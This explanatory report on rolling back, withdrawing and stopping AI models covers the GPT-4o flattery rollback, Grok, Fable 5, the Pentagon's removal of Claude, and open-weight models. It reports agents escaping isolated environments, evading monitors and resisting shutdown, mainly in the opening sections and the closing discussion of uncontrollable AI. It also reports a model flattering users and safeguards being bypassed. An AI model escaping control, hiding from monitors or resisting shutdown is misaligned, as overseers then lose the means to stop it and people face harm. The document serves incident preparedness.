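By its own account, OpenAI met both of its written conditions. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. Some of them escaped from closed environments, moved between systems, reached the live internet and communicated when they were supposed to be isolated. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company then fixed the flaws and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems before resuming. The Straits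 Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that the company barred internet access. Neither article mentions the improvements in alignment that the spokesperson had asked for.

In a statement about the exercise quoted by The Tribune, OpenAI said it had found no easy way for an agent to reach the internet while staying hidden from its monitors. This doesn't rule out difficult routes, or routes that the monitors could see. The agents in the July incidents were persistent enough to use difficult routes. The decision to resume therefore relies heavily on the monitors detecting such attempts and on staff stopping the run quickly when they do.

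Independent evidence about the monitors is mixed. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal monitoring during a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. OpenAI told them that it had since fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. Nobody outside the company appears to have tested the improved shutdown system, even though the old one was what failed on 20 September.

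OpenAI may also have missed a second incident that weekend. Transluce, an independent AI research group, reported evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. Kahn writes that OpenAI had not answered questions about it. If the report is correct, OpenAI designed its fixes around only one of the two incidents.

OpenAI never resumed training the model that had questioned the chatbot. The training had already been penalising this behaviour correctly, but the agent got out anyway, so OpenAI had little reason to expect that more of the same training would stop it. If the training had encouraged the agent to get out, fixing the reward might have been enough.

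## Rolling back or withdrawing a model that many people use

When OpenAI locked away its research model in July 2026, only a few of its staff lost access to it. A public model can have hundreds of millions of users, as well as businesses whose products stop working without it. If such a model is faulty, the developer usually prefers a rollback because it keeps the service running, whereas withdrawing the model leaves customers to find a replacement.

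### How a rollback works

A developer has to prepare for a rollback before it releases the new version. It needs to keep the old weights and the instructions, filters and software that ran with them, because old weights may behave differently with new instructions.

A rollback also requires enough servers, because staff have to load the old version onto each server before that server can use it. Suppose a service needs 1,000 servers to handle its traffic and has 100 spare. Staff load the old version onto the spare servers and send them a tenth of the traffic, which frees another 100 servers to convert. Moving everyone takes ten rounds, or 20 hours if each round takes two hours. With 250 spare servers, it takes four rounds, or eight hours. A developer with 1,000 spare servers could move everyone in one round, but would be paying for twice as many servers as it normally needs.

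Moving too many servers at once can cause an outage, as happened at OpenAI on 4 March (OpenAI, 2026). A protective mechanism had paused the system that assigns servers to models, but other software kept adding changes to the queue. When the pause ended, the queued changes all ran at once and took many servers out of service. Several models slowed down or returned errors for about 30 minutes, until engineers reassigned servers by hand. OpenAI was not rolling back a model that day, but a rollback reassigns servers in much the same way. The outage also suggests clearing any queued changes before restarting after a halt.

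Moving traffic in stages also lets staff compare the two versions. They can give both the same test questions and see whether complaints fall among the users they have moved. If the old version fails the tests too, the fault either predates the last update or lies outside the weights.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

The best-documented rollback of a popular model is that of GPT-4o in April 2025. GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million active users. OpenAI began releasing an update to the model on 24 April and finished the next day, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

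The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data. One change rewarded the model during training for answers that users had given a thumbs-up. People tend to like answers that agree with them, and OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main reward signal that had limited flattery.

OpenAI's tests before release had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery that could have confirmed this. It sided with the users and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

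OpenAI watched the model's behaviour over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night, it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before every conversation. It began the rollback on Monday 28 April. On Tuesday, Sam Altman posted that all free users were back on the old version and that paying users would follow, as quoted in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*. By late Tuesday, everyone had the old version.

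The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. Users had already had the faulty version for more than two days before OpenAI changed anything, so a test for flattery would probably have helped them more than a faster rollback. OpenAI has since added such tests to its release process.

Going back one version may not have removed the whole fault. Altman had complained that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" made the model too flattering, according to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo*, and OpenAI described the restored version's answers only as "more balanced". The rollback also removed the improvements to memory and data that had come in the same update.

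### Faults in the instructions

Changing a system prompt is much faster than changing a model, because it needs no extra servers. OpenAI changed the prompt on Sunday night to reduce the harm while it prepared the rollback. But a system prompt only steers the model, so a tendency learned in training can resurface when a conversation takes an unexpected turn.

Sometimes a chatbot misbehaves because of its instructions. On 8 July 2025, X's chatbot Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" in public replies. According to xAI's timeline, reported in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, an update to the software around Grok accidentally added outdated instructions at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI paused Grok's replies.

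xAI deleted posts and added a check to block hate speech before Grok published it, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025) reported. It later removed the outdated instructions, restructured the system and published the new prompt. Pausing the replies was a sensible first step because Grok was posting in public, where every bad answer could spread. The pause also applied only to Grok's replies on X, so it was much narrower than shutting down the model.

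Within five days, xAI and Musk gave three explanations that call for different remedies. On 9 July, Musk wrote that Grok had been too compliant with users, which would call for better resistance to manipulation. In its apology, xAI blamed the outdated instructions and described the fault as "independent of the underlying language model", according to KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). If that is right, rolling back the model would not have helped, because the older weights would have received the same bad instructions. But on 12 July, in a post quoted in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*, Musk wrote that he had spent several hours on the system prompt without success because of "garbage" at the foundation model level, and he promised that the next foundation model would be better.

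All three explanations could be partly true, since bad instructions do more damage when a model follows instructions too readily. xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt in May, when Grok repeatedly brought up false claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Staff can separate the causes by testing the old and new weights with both the old and new instructions. They should restore the old prompt if the new instructions cause the fault, and roll back the model if the new weights do.

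| Where the fault lies | What staff change | What the change requires | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Restore the earlier system prompt | A saved copy of the prompt | Leaves any bad tendency in the weights |
| Filters | Retrain or tighten the filter | Examples of what it missed | Blocks more harmless requests |
| Weights | Return to an earlier version | The old weights and enough servers | Loses the new version's improvements |

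### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

The closest parallel in 2026 is Anthropic's withdrawal of Claude Fable 5, which it released on 9 June. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but much stronger safeguards. Anthropic reversed one of those safeguards almost immediately. Goel (2026) reported in *Anthropic: 'We made the wrong tradeoff' in new model guardrails* that the safeguard had been silently limiting what some AI researchers could do with Fable 5. After they objected, Anthropic began openly redirecting the flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The reversal took two days at most because Anthropic did not have to replace Fable 5.

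The next change was far more disruptive. Anthropic received a US government order at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June to cut off all foreign nationals from both models, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Moon's *Anthropic blocks all customers' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported the suspension seven hours after the order arrived.

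In Anthropic's own apps, new sessions automatically opened with the user's default model or Opus 4.8, but sessions already running on Fable 5 ended with an error. Businesses that had built Fable 5 into their own software were worse off because their requests to it failed, as am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* explains. Anthropic advised them to switch to other models.

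The government had acted after Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and models from two other companies. Anthropic had an interest in showing that the order was unnecessary. But if its tests are right, the users it moved to Opus 4.8 still had access to the ability that had worried the government.

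Anthropic restored access on its own platforms on 1 July, after 19 days, and cloud companies were to follow. It kept the model and added a filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocks more ordinary programming requests than before, which inconveniences programmers less than losing the whole model did.

### When an earlier version doesn't help

The more releases come out before anyone notices a fault, the more likely it is that the previous version has it too. Mint's *ChatGPT becomes smarter, less verbose and better at remembering you* mentions a "Goblin" issue in ChatGPT's answers that also appeared in GPT-5.5. Such a quirk may be harmless, but a dangerous fault could spread to new versions in the same way.

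Staff can find the last sound version by testing the middle one, then repeating the process on whichever half contains the change from sound to faulty. With 16 saved versions, this takes four rounds of testing instead of up to 16. The method works only if the fault stayed in every version after it first appeared and staff can reproduce it reliably.

The last sound version may also be out of service by then. When GPT-5.5 Instant replaced GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI kept the older model available to paying users for three months. It scheduled GPT-5.5 for removal from ChatGPT on 14 October 2026, less than six months after its release, according to Дорошенко in *OpenAI відправляє GPT-5.5 «на пенсію» через пів року після релізу*. A developer that has kept a retired model's weights still has to find servers to run it and check that it works with current tools. The old version may also have weaknesses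 that later versions fixed.

A rollback can also miss business customers. Many of them pin a version, meaning their software requests it by its exact name so that an update can't change their product unexpectedly. If the developer changes only the default version, customers who pinned the faulty version keep using it. The developer can switch off that version, but those customers' requests will then fail. It can instead redirect the requests to another version, which keeps their products running, but on a model they have never tested. Redirection is probably better for a chatbot that recommends films, but for software that checks drug doses, an error message is safer than an untested answer.

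Some customers have also trained their own variant of a model on the developer's servers. The variant has its own weights and may have inherited the fault, so replacing the original does not fix it. O'Brien and colleagues include withdrawing individual variants in their list of restrictions. The customer then has to repeat the training on an older version, which requires the original training data and new tests. None of these measures affects copies on customers' own machines.

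### How long it takes to remove a model

Removing a model that people depend on can take months. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered all US federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to allow the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. WBHM's *President Trump bans Anthropic from use in government systems* reports that he allowed six months to phase out the products. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, set the same late-August deadline for the Pentagon.

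The Pentagon took 220 days to remove Anthropic's products, 39 more than planned. On 5 October, it told the BBC that it had stopped using them, but people familiar with the matter said that Claude had still been in use the week before, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*.

Claude was part of Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence, which the technology company Palantir operates. Analysts used it to sort through large amounts of data, identify possible targets and write briefings. Lauren Kahn, a former US defence official at Georgetown University, told the BBC that the delay showed such models are "not just plug and play". By 1 May, the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other technology companies in its classified systems, according to Harris and Cho's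 *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. But it was still testing possible replacements in June, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

The 220 days probably overstate how long the technical work had to take. The Pentagon had a strong reason to delay, because the United States and Israel attacked Iran the day after the order and it used Claude in operations there. The order was also in dispute in court. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports that an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk on 25 September, ten days before the Pentagon confirmed that it had stopped using Claude. The BBC could not establish the reason for the delay. Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* reported that some defence contractors were replacing Claude within days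 of the order.

The order did not have the intended effect outside the Pentagon. In August, a federal court in California sided with Anthropic against the broader restrictions. By late October, use of Claude in federal civilian agencies had grown about 20-fold in a year, according to company figures in Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*.

The Pentagon could keep using Claude while it looked for a replacement, but in an emergency, customers would lose a model as soon as its developer shut it down. They would then have to rebuild their systems while those systems were failing. Fable 5 was relatively easy to withdraw because it was three days old and few customers could have come to rely on it.

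### Too few alternatives

Real outages offer little evidence about a long shutdown. The outage on 4 March lasted half an hour and many requests still succeeded, so much of the affected software could retry its failed requests, which wouldn't work if the model were gone for weeks.

A business that loses access to a model can switch to a competitor, but competitors may not have room for every customer at once. Suppose three companies handle 50%, 30% and 20% of all requests, and each uses 80% of its capacity. If the largest shuts down, the other two have room for only another 12.5% of all requests, a quarter of what the largest was handling. They would have to turn customers away or slow the service for everyone. Hospitals and emergency services could then compete for capacity with people planning holidays, unless the remaining companies had agreed beforehand whose requests to handle first.

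A competitor's model may also have the same weakness, as Anthropic found when it tested other companies' models after the Fable 5 order. In O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical case, attackers defeat one company's filters, and the industry holds emergency meetings to decide whether to remove other models too. Businesses may therefore need a backup that doesn't use AI. A delivery firm could use a simple program that plans routes less efficiently, and a bank could rely on staff who still know how to review loan applications.

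### Protests over the retirement of GPT-4o

Some people depend on a model emotionally. In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed earlier models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o. Many users found the new model colder. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI GPT-4o ilə vidalaşır* (2026), OpenAI reversed the decision after 24 hours. It brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers, and Altman said removing the old models so suddenly had been a mistake.

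OpenAI tried again to withdraw GPT-4o in early 2026, this time with a warning in January. Only 0.1% of users were still choosing the model each day, according to The Daily Dot's *ChatGPT is retiring some of its models ahead of Valentine's Day*, but that would be half a million people even if ChatGPT had no more users than in spring 2025. OpenAI removed the model on 13 February and moved existing conversations to GPT-5.2.

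More than 20,000 people reportedly signed a petition to keep GPT-4o, and some users threatened to cancel their subscriptions or wrote to OpenAI's investors. National Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users* describes research by Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University, who analysed nearly 1,500 posts about the model's first removal. In more than a third of the posts, users treated GPT-4o as more than a tool, and in over a fifth they called it a companion. People who post about losing a model are probably more attached to it than most users, so these proportions don't apply to ChatGPT users in general.

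OpenAI did not back down the second time it withdrew GPT-4o. The warning may have helped, but the company also had less to lose because so few people were still using the model.

OpenAI planned these retirements and could choose the date. If a developer had to withdraw a model because it was encouraging delusions or self-harm, the users most attached to it might also be the ones it was harming, and losing it suddenly could distress them further. The developer should still withdraw the model, but should tell these users plainly what has happened, let them keep their old conversations and direct them to human support.

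### Whether preparation makes withdrawal easier

Developers have commercial reasons to delay withdrawing a model. O'Brien and colleagues point out that customers may leave for a competitor, and that a cautious company can fall behind rivals that keep selling. Anthropic objected to the Fable 5 order partly on these grounds, arguing that a narrow flaw did not justify recalling a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". It added that the same standard would halt new releases across the industry. A large user base is a reason to choose a narrower remedy where one would work, but it can also increase the harm from a dangerous model because more people are exposed to the fault.

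The opposing argument is that developers can reduce this disruption by preparing in advance. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers agree on backup systems with customers and write possible restrictions into contracts. With a good backup, stopping a model causes less disruption, so a stop is worthwhile at a lower probability of harm. The GPT-4o rollback supports this argument, because OpenAI had a usable earlier version and was able to replace a model used by hundreds of millions of people in about a day. The Pentagon had other suppliers but no replacement ready inside Maven, and it needed seven months.

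Releasing a model in stages also helps, because the developer may find a fault while few people depend on the model. OpenAI and Anthropic already give some models to selected partners first (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). The US government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). But a small group can miss faults that appear only in ordinary use. For example, the people who tried the flattering GPT-4o update before its release liked it.

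Developers can't rely on the usual notice periods in an emergency. OpenAI gave users 30 days' notice before removing GPT-4.5 from ChatGPT and 90 days' notice for o3, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives GPT-5.5 Instant a readability upgrade*. What remains possible depends on how fast the harm is spreading:

| Measure | If the harm can wait a day or two | If the harm is spreading by the minute |
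|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | A few hours' warning, with priority for hospitals and other critical users | None, so customers learn of the stop as it happens |
| Backup model | Staff can test an earlier version before moving users to it | Only a backup that staff have already tested and have servers for |
| Staged limits | Staff can move traffic gradually and watch for problems | Only limits that work at once, such as cutting off the model's tools |

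OpenAI was right to take a day over the rollback, because the model's flattery was not urgent enough to justify risking an outage. If a model were helping attackers shut down power stations, the developer would have to stop it immediately, even if some customers had no backup. The developer could then restore service using an older model it had confirmed was safe, starting with the customers who needed it most.

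## Models whose copies the developer cannot reach

Anthropic could disable Fable 5 worldwide within hours of the US government's order in June 2026, because every copy ran on servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners controlled. If Anthropic had published the weights three days earlier, the order would have achieved very little. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) uses the case to show that a developer loses control of a model once it publishes the weights.

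Banning users doesn't work on an open-weight model because people can download it and run it without an account. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks within days. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cites public reports that the attacker used an open-source hacking tool powered by a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights. If the attacker ran a downloaded copy, DeepSeek could not have stopped the attacker by banning an account.

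A downloaded model also lacks the filters that a developer runs on its own servers. It may still refuse dangerous requests if the developer trained it to, but anyone who has the weights can train it to comply. The committee estimates that removing the safeguards from the newest model by Zhipu, another Chinese company, costs a few thousand dollars in computing.

Shutting down the developer's servers leaves everyone else's copies running with the same fault. Each person who runs a copy can stop it as they would any other agent, but nobody can stop every copy or even list them all.

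A developer may also be unable to reach copies of a model that has been stolen. A thief who wants to use the model secretly has a reason not to share it, so there may be only a few copies to find. But if the thief publishes the weights, anyone can copy them. In early 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA language model only to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a link on the forum 4chan that let anyone download them through BitTorrent, a system for passing files directly between users. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but it could not remove them from the computers of the people sharing the file.

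### What remains after a withdrawal

In April 2024, researchers at Microsoft published the WizardLM-2 language models and removed them about a day later because they had forgotten to test them for toxic output, which Microsoft required before a release. The withdrawal closed the official download page but had little other effect. Other people had already downloaded the weights, and some uploaded copies to Hugging Face under their own names. Commercial services kept offering the largest version. This was legal because the researchers had released the models under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that the licensor cannot revoke.

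The longer a model has been available, the more altered versions there are. Users compress models to run on smaller computers and retrain them for new tasks. The American Action Forum, a US policy institute, reports that Hugging Face hosts more than 113,000 models derived from Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba. If Alibaba withdrew one Qwen model because of a dangerous fault, someone would have to work out which of the derived models had inherited the fault.

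Companies sometimes release a version of a model without naming the original. The coding company Cursor built its main model, Composer 2, on Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese developer Moonshot. According to the House committees, this became public only after an outside developer identified the Chinese model (Constantin, 2026, *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds*). Until then, a Cursor customer who read a warning about Kimi would not have known that it applied to them.

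Withdrawing a dataset has similar limits. In December 2023, the German non-profit LAION took down LAION-5B, a list of links to more than five billion images, after Stanford researchers found suspected child abuse material among them. LAION published a cleaned version the following August. But people who had saved the old list could keep it, and image generators trained on part of the data, including Stable Diffusion, remained in use.

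A withdrawal is still worthwhile if the danger is an accident. Suppose 10,000 businesses run a faulty model, and each has a 1% chance of a serious failure in the next year. Without a withdrawal, about 100 businesses will have a serious failure. If 90% stop using the model, the expected number falls to 10. A withdrawal does little to stop a criminal, who needs only one copy and can find it almost as easily after 9,000 businesses have deleted theirs.

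### What hosts, cloud companies and the police can do

A hosting site such as Hugging Face can delete a model's page within minutes and search for other copies by their hash, a short code computed from a file's contents. But changing even one weight changes the hash, so this search misses altered versions. Staff can look for those by name, or by parent model if the uploader listed it. File-sharing networks like the one that spread LLaMA have no central staff to remove copies.

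The developer may also be able to end users' licences. Apache 2.0 doesn't allow this, but some companies write their own terms. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. A developer with such agreements knows who those users are and could tell them to stop using the model. A large company would probably obey to avoid a lawsuit, but a criminal using the model to steal from banks would not.

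Cloud companies have more power over these models, because the largest ones need more memory than an ordinary computer has, so many users rent machines to run them. A cloud company can easily stop offering a model as a service. Finding customers who have installed the model themselves on rented machines is harder, because it may require looking at their private data. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, writes that the US government was reportedly considering making companies liable for hosting Chinese models, which would give them a reason to look. Liability could also affect legitimate businesses such as Airbnb, which runs its own versions of Qwen on American servers. It would not affect cloud companies outside US jurisdiction or models small enough to run on a laptop.

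Honest users need a warning and a corrected version of the model. The developer can publish both, but it can't install the correction on other people's machines and has no complete list of whom to warn. Governments could help compile that list. The Trump administration is considering whether to make US companies disclose their use of Chinese models, according to Reuters' *SpaceX's Cursor weighs phasing out Chinese AI models over geopolitical risk*. The aim is to discourage companies from using them, but the disclosures would also show whom to warn in an emergency.

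Protecting likely targets is the only one of these measures that works no matter who has a copy of the model. Software makers can repair the flaws that a model could exploit, and companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer is trying to assemble a virus. But defenders may have little time. In September 2026, an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Five months is too little time for a hospital that replaces its software every few years to prepare.

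Police can also trace an attacker through network records and payments and seize the computers. They don't need to know which model the attacker used. But tracing usually takes too long to stop an attack in progress, and it depends on foreign police if the attacker is abroad. Seizing rented machines may also cut off other customers who share them. And the attacker may have a backup, since a model with a trillion weights stored at half a byte each takes up only 500 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

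### How long it would take to remove Chinese models

On 20 November 2026, the chairs of two US House committees published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. According to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), the chairs warned that removing the models once they are established would take several years and cost taxpayers billions.

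The chairs take this estimate from the removal of Chinese telecommunications equipment. A House committee warned about Huawei and ZTE in 2012, but phone companies kept buying their products, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace them. For AI models, the chairs say only that replacement can take months of work, although they expect models to be much harder to trace than equipment.

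The delivery company DoorDash told the committees that replacing one model built into a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch most other uses almost at once. So a company that knows where it uses a model would probably need months at most to replace it. The Pentagon knew it was using Claude and took 220 days to remove it. The whole economy would more plausibly take years, because many businesses would first have to discover that a product they bought contains a Chinese model.

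All these figures are for replacing a model while the service continues. In an emergency, a company can switch off its own copy immediately if it can manage without the model. For Airbnb, that would mean losing an assistant that handles about 80,000 conversations a day with guests and hosts, and another system that summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash uses 25 families of Chinese models, counting only those that cost it at least $5,000 to run. Cursor told the committees that it planned to explore phasing out Chinese models, but has set no timetable.

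There are no reliable figures for the use of open-weight models across the economy. *America Needs Homegrown Open-Weight Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that in August, open-weight models, most of them Chinese, accounted for 60% of the text that American customers processed through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup* (UA.News) reports that Chinese developers had 73% of OpenRouter traffic from customers in all countries in the latest week it covers, with data up to 3 December. OpenRouter's customers are not typical, and American models had 81% of the app download market in the third quarter. But OpenRouter's figures also leave out companies that run models on their own machines, and those copies are the hardest to withdraw.

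Committee chairs Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, both Republicans who want the United States to rely less on Chinese technology, announced their findings in the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). They recommend barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, developing American open-weight models, and requiring an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product.

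Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, supported the report and said companies would always ignore security to save money. Uren agrees that the United States needs its own open-weight models but finds the chairs "a bit handwavy" about the security risks. The chairs warn of problems that ordinary tests might miss, but Uren thinks any AI system could have such problems. He is more worried that American developers will lose on price, since their models can cost up to 30 times as much per unit of text.

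Other objections predate the report. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argued that open-weight systems are not inherently less secure than closed ones, and that American rules penalising them would give other countries the lead in open models. *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026), in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, quoted Chinese experts who called the inquiry politically motivated and predicted higher costs for American consumers. Even if the critics are right that today's models don't need removing, Airbnb and thousands of other users would still have to remove a future version of Qwen if it had a serious fault.

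### When regaining control may be impossible

People made the copies discussed so far. In his May 2026 paper on catastrophic incidents, Gruetzemacher also considers AI systems that spread by themselves and resist removal. He separates cases where regaining control would be extremely costly from those where it would be impossible.

If people can regain control of the system, governments need a plan to contain it, remove it and repair the damage. Such a plan is useless if control cannot be regained, so all the work has to happen beforehand, by changing the physical world so that people would keep some means of regaining control. For example, robots could stop working unless a system under human control regularly renewed their permission, and power stations could have physical off switches that no software can override.

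Gruetzemacher then divides the recoverable cases by whether the AI is working against the people trying to stop it. If many AI systems accidentally set one another off, as trading programs can in a stock market crash, breaking the connection between them may be enough. For this he recommends automatic circuit breakers that disconnect the systems if the breaker fails. By contrast, when OpenAI's kill switch failed on 20 September, the agent kept running. An AI that is resisting can adapt to each measure, so he wants people to authorise increasingly severe steps and keep each one in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

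For both kinds of incident, he sorts the measures into three classes by how much infrastructure they disrupt:

| Class | Typical measures | Damage from the measures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Stop the system's instances or isolate one data centre | Mostly limited to that facility and its customers |
| 1 | Shut down groups of data centres or parts of the internet | An outage lasting days could cause severe supply shortages |
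| 2 | Shut down power and industrial production over wide areas | Billions of people could lose food, water or medical care |

One of his examples of a Class 0 incident is an agent that attacks other systems from a data centre until its operator ends the instance and moves future tests somewhere more secure. OpenAI's July incident was similar. The other two classes remain hypothetical.

Gruetzemacher suggests using a class of measures only when the expected damage from the incident is about as large as the damage the measures would cause. Suppose a national power cut would kill 100,000 people. If officials think there is a 10% chance that the threat is real and that the power cut would end it, the threat would have to endanger at least a million lives to justify the cut. He therefore requires extremely high confidence before a Class 2 shutdown, but concedes that officials may not reach that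 confidence quickly.

Gruetzemacher also discusses a 2025 study by Vermeer, a researcher at the policy institute RAND, of last resorts against an AI that has spread across the internet. One is to release another AI to hunt down its copies or use up the computing power they need. Neither kind of AI exists yet. Gruetzemacher thinks one that hunts copies would probably need as much freedom as the AI it was chasing, so it could become a second emergency. Vermeer is unsure whether one that uses up computing power could compete with a rogue AI for it.

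Another option is to shut down the internet, which would also stop payments, deliveries and much of the emergency response. Vermeer considers a complete global shutdown particularly difficult. A partial one would be easier, but the AI would probably keep spreading wherever the internet still worked. The most destructive option is a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere, which produces an electromagnetic pulse that can disable electronics over a very large area. The pulse would damage hospitals and water systems as well as data centres, and another country could mistake the explosion for the start of a war.

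None of these shutdowns reliably deletes the weights. A copy on an unplugged drive would survive an internet shutdown or a power cut, and somebody could restart it afterwards. Gruetzemacher therefore treats removing the threat as a separate step, and warns that lifting the restrictions before completing it would bring back the original danger. Keeping the networks off until people had replaced the equipment would be safer, but he doubts anyone would choose this unless the damage was already close to threatening humanity's survival.

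Removal would be even harder if the weights were already public before the AI began to spread, because many copies would belong to people who had downloaded them for ordinary reasons. Gruetzemacher's framework offers little help with finding these copies, since he leaves detection and verification for future work. He also acknowledges that he has not dealt with international coordination, which a government would need as soon as copies crossed its borders.

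### The case for open weights

Many users choose open-weight models because nobody can withdraw them. Security teams that relied on Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to find flaws lost access under the June order, while a criminal with a downloaded model could continue. Defenders who have their own copies of a model can't suddenly lose it because of a government order or a developer's bankruptcy. They still need their own computers to run it, because a cloud company can cut off anyone who rents.

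Microsoft (2026) similarly argues in an open letter that open weights prevent users from becoming locked into one provider. Meta and Nvidia signed it too, and more than 230 other companies and groups later joined. Some signatories have a commercial interest. Nvidia, for example, sells chips to people who run their own models. But the signatories acknowledge that developers can't control weights after releasing them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

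Open weights also make faults easier to study. Outside researchers can reproduce a failure without asking the developer's permission, and can keep testing a version after the developer has retired it. With a hosted model, they depend on the developer for access, and the developer may be embarrassed by what they find. A business that discovers a fault can retrain its own copy instead of waiting for a fix from the developer.

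Whether these benefits outweigh the loss of the developer's ability to shut the model down depends on how well people can defend against the worst misuse. A model that finds software flaws helps both attackers and defenders, and defenders can benefit more if they repair the flaws quickly. Publishing a model that helps design a dangerous virus is much harder to justify, because developing and distributing a vaccine takes far longer than repairing software.

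Restricting American models may not stop developers elsewhere from publishing theirs. Zhipu (Z.ai) released its open-weight GLM-5.2 in mid-June, shortly after the order against Anthropic. Angelopoulos, who heads the model-ranking company Arena, told Fortune (2026) that restricting an American model can immediately create an opening for a Chinese competitor. This is a good argument against restricting models no more dangerous than those already available, but a weak one for publishing a model far ahead of them.

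### What staged release can replace

Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, so a developer can offer the model to testers first, then to the public as a hosted service, and publish the weights last. In 2019, OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in four sizes over about nine months, starting with the smallest, so it could watch for misuse before publishing the largest.

A developer that hosts a model before releasing its weights can still ban misusers and roll back a faulty version during that period. A few weeks of hosted use would have given Microsoft's researchers time to notice the missing toxicity test before anyone had the weights. The delay also gives software makers time to fix flaws that the model can find. An article in Tech Policy Press takes a similar middle position, opposing a ban on open-weight models but supporting a requirement that developers reduce foreseeable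 risks to an acceptable level.

However, a hosted trial can't show everything people will do with the weights. O'Brien and colleagues point out that users can find ways to make a model more capable long after its release, for example by connecting it to new tools. With a hosted model, the developer can respond by restricting access. Before publishing weights, the developer has to test what the model can do without its safeguards and after further training for harmful tasks, though someone may later invent a more effective method than the ones it tested.

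Developers should therefore test a model more strictly before publishing its weights than before hosting it. Suppose a fault causes $1 million of harm a month and takes three months to discover. If the developer can then withdraw the model, the harm totals $3 million. If the weights are public and people keep using them for three years, it could reach $36 million. A 5% chance of such a fault has an expected cost of $150,000 for the hosted model and up to $1.8 million for the published one, so the developer could justify spending far more to find the fault before publication.

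## What must be ready before an incident

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can stop it after release, but only by means that staff set up beforehand. Nobody can compile a reliable list of running copies while an agent is starting new ones, and a customer can't test a backup in the middle of an outage. Bans take preparation too, but of a different kind:

| Need | To ban a user | To stop a model |
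|---|---|---|
| Notice the harm | Abuse detection that covers an account's whole history | Monitors on what agents do, in tests and training as well as in products |
| Find everything involved | Ways to link accounts, such as shared payment details | A current list of every running instance and saved checkpoint |
| Act | Tools that close logins, keys and open sessions together | A stop control on machines and logins that the model can't reach |
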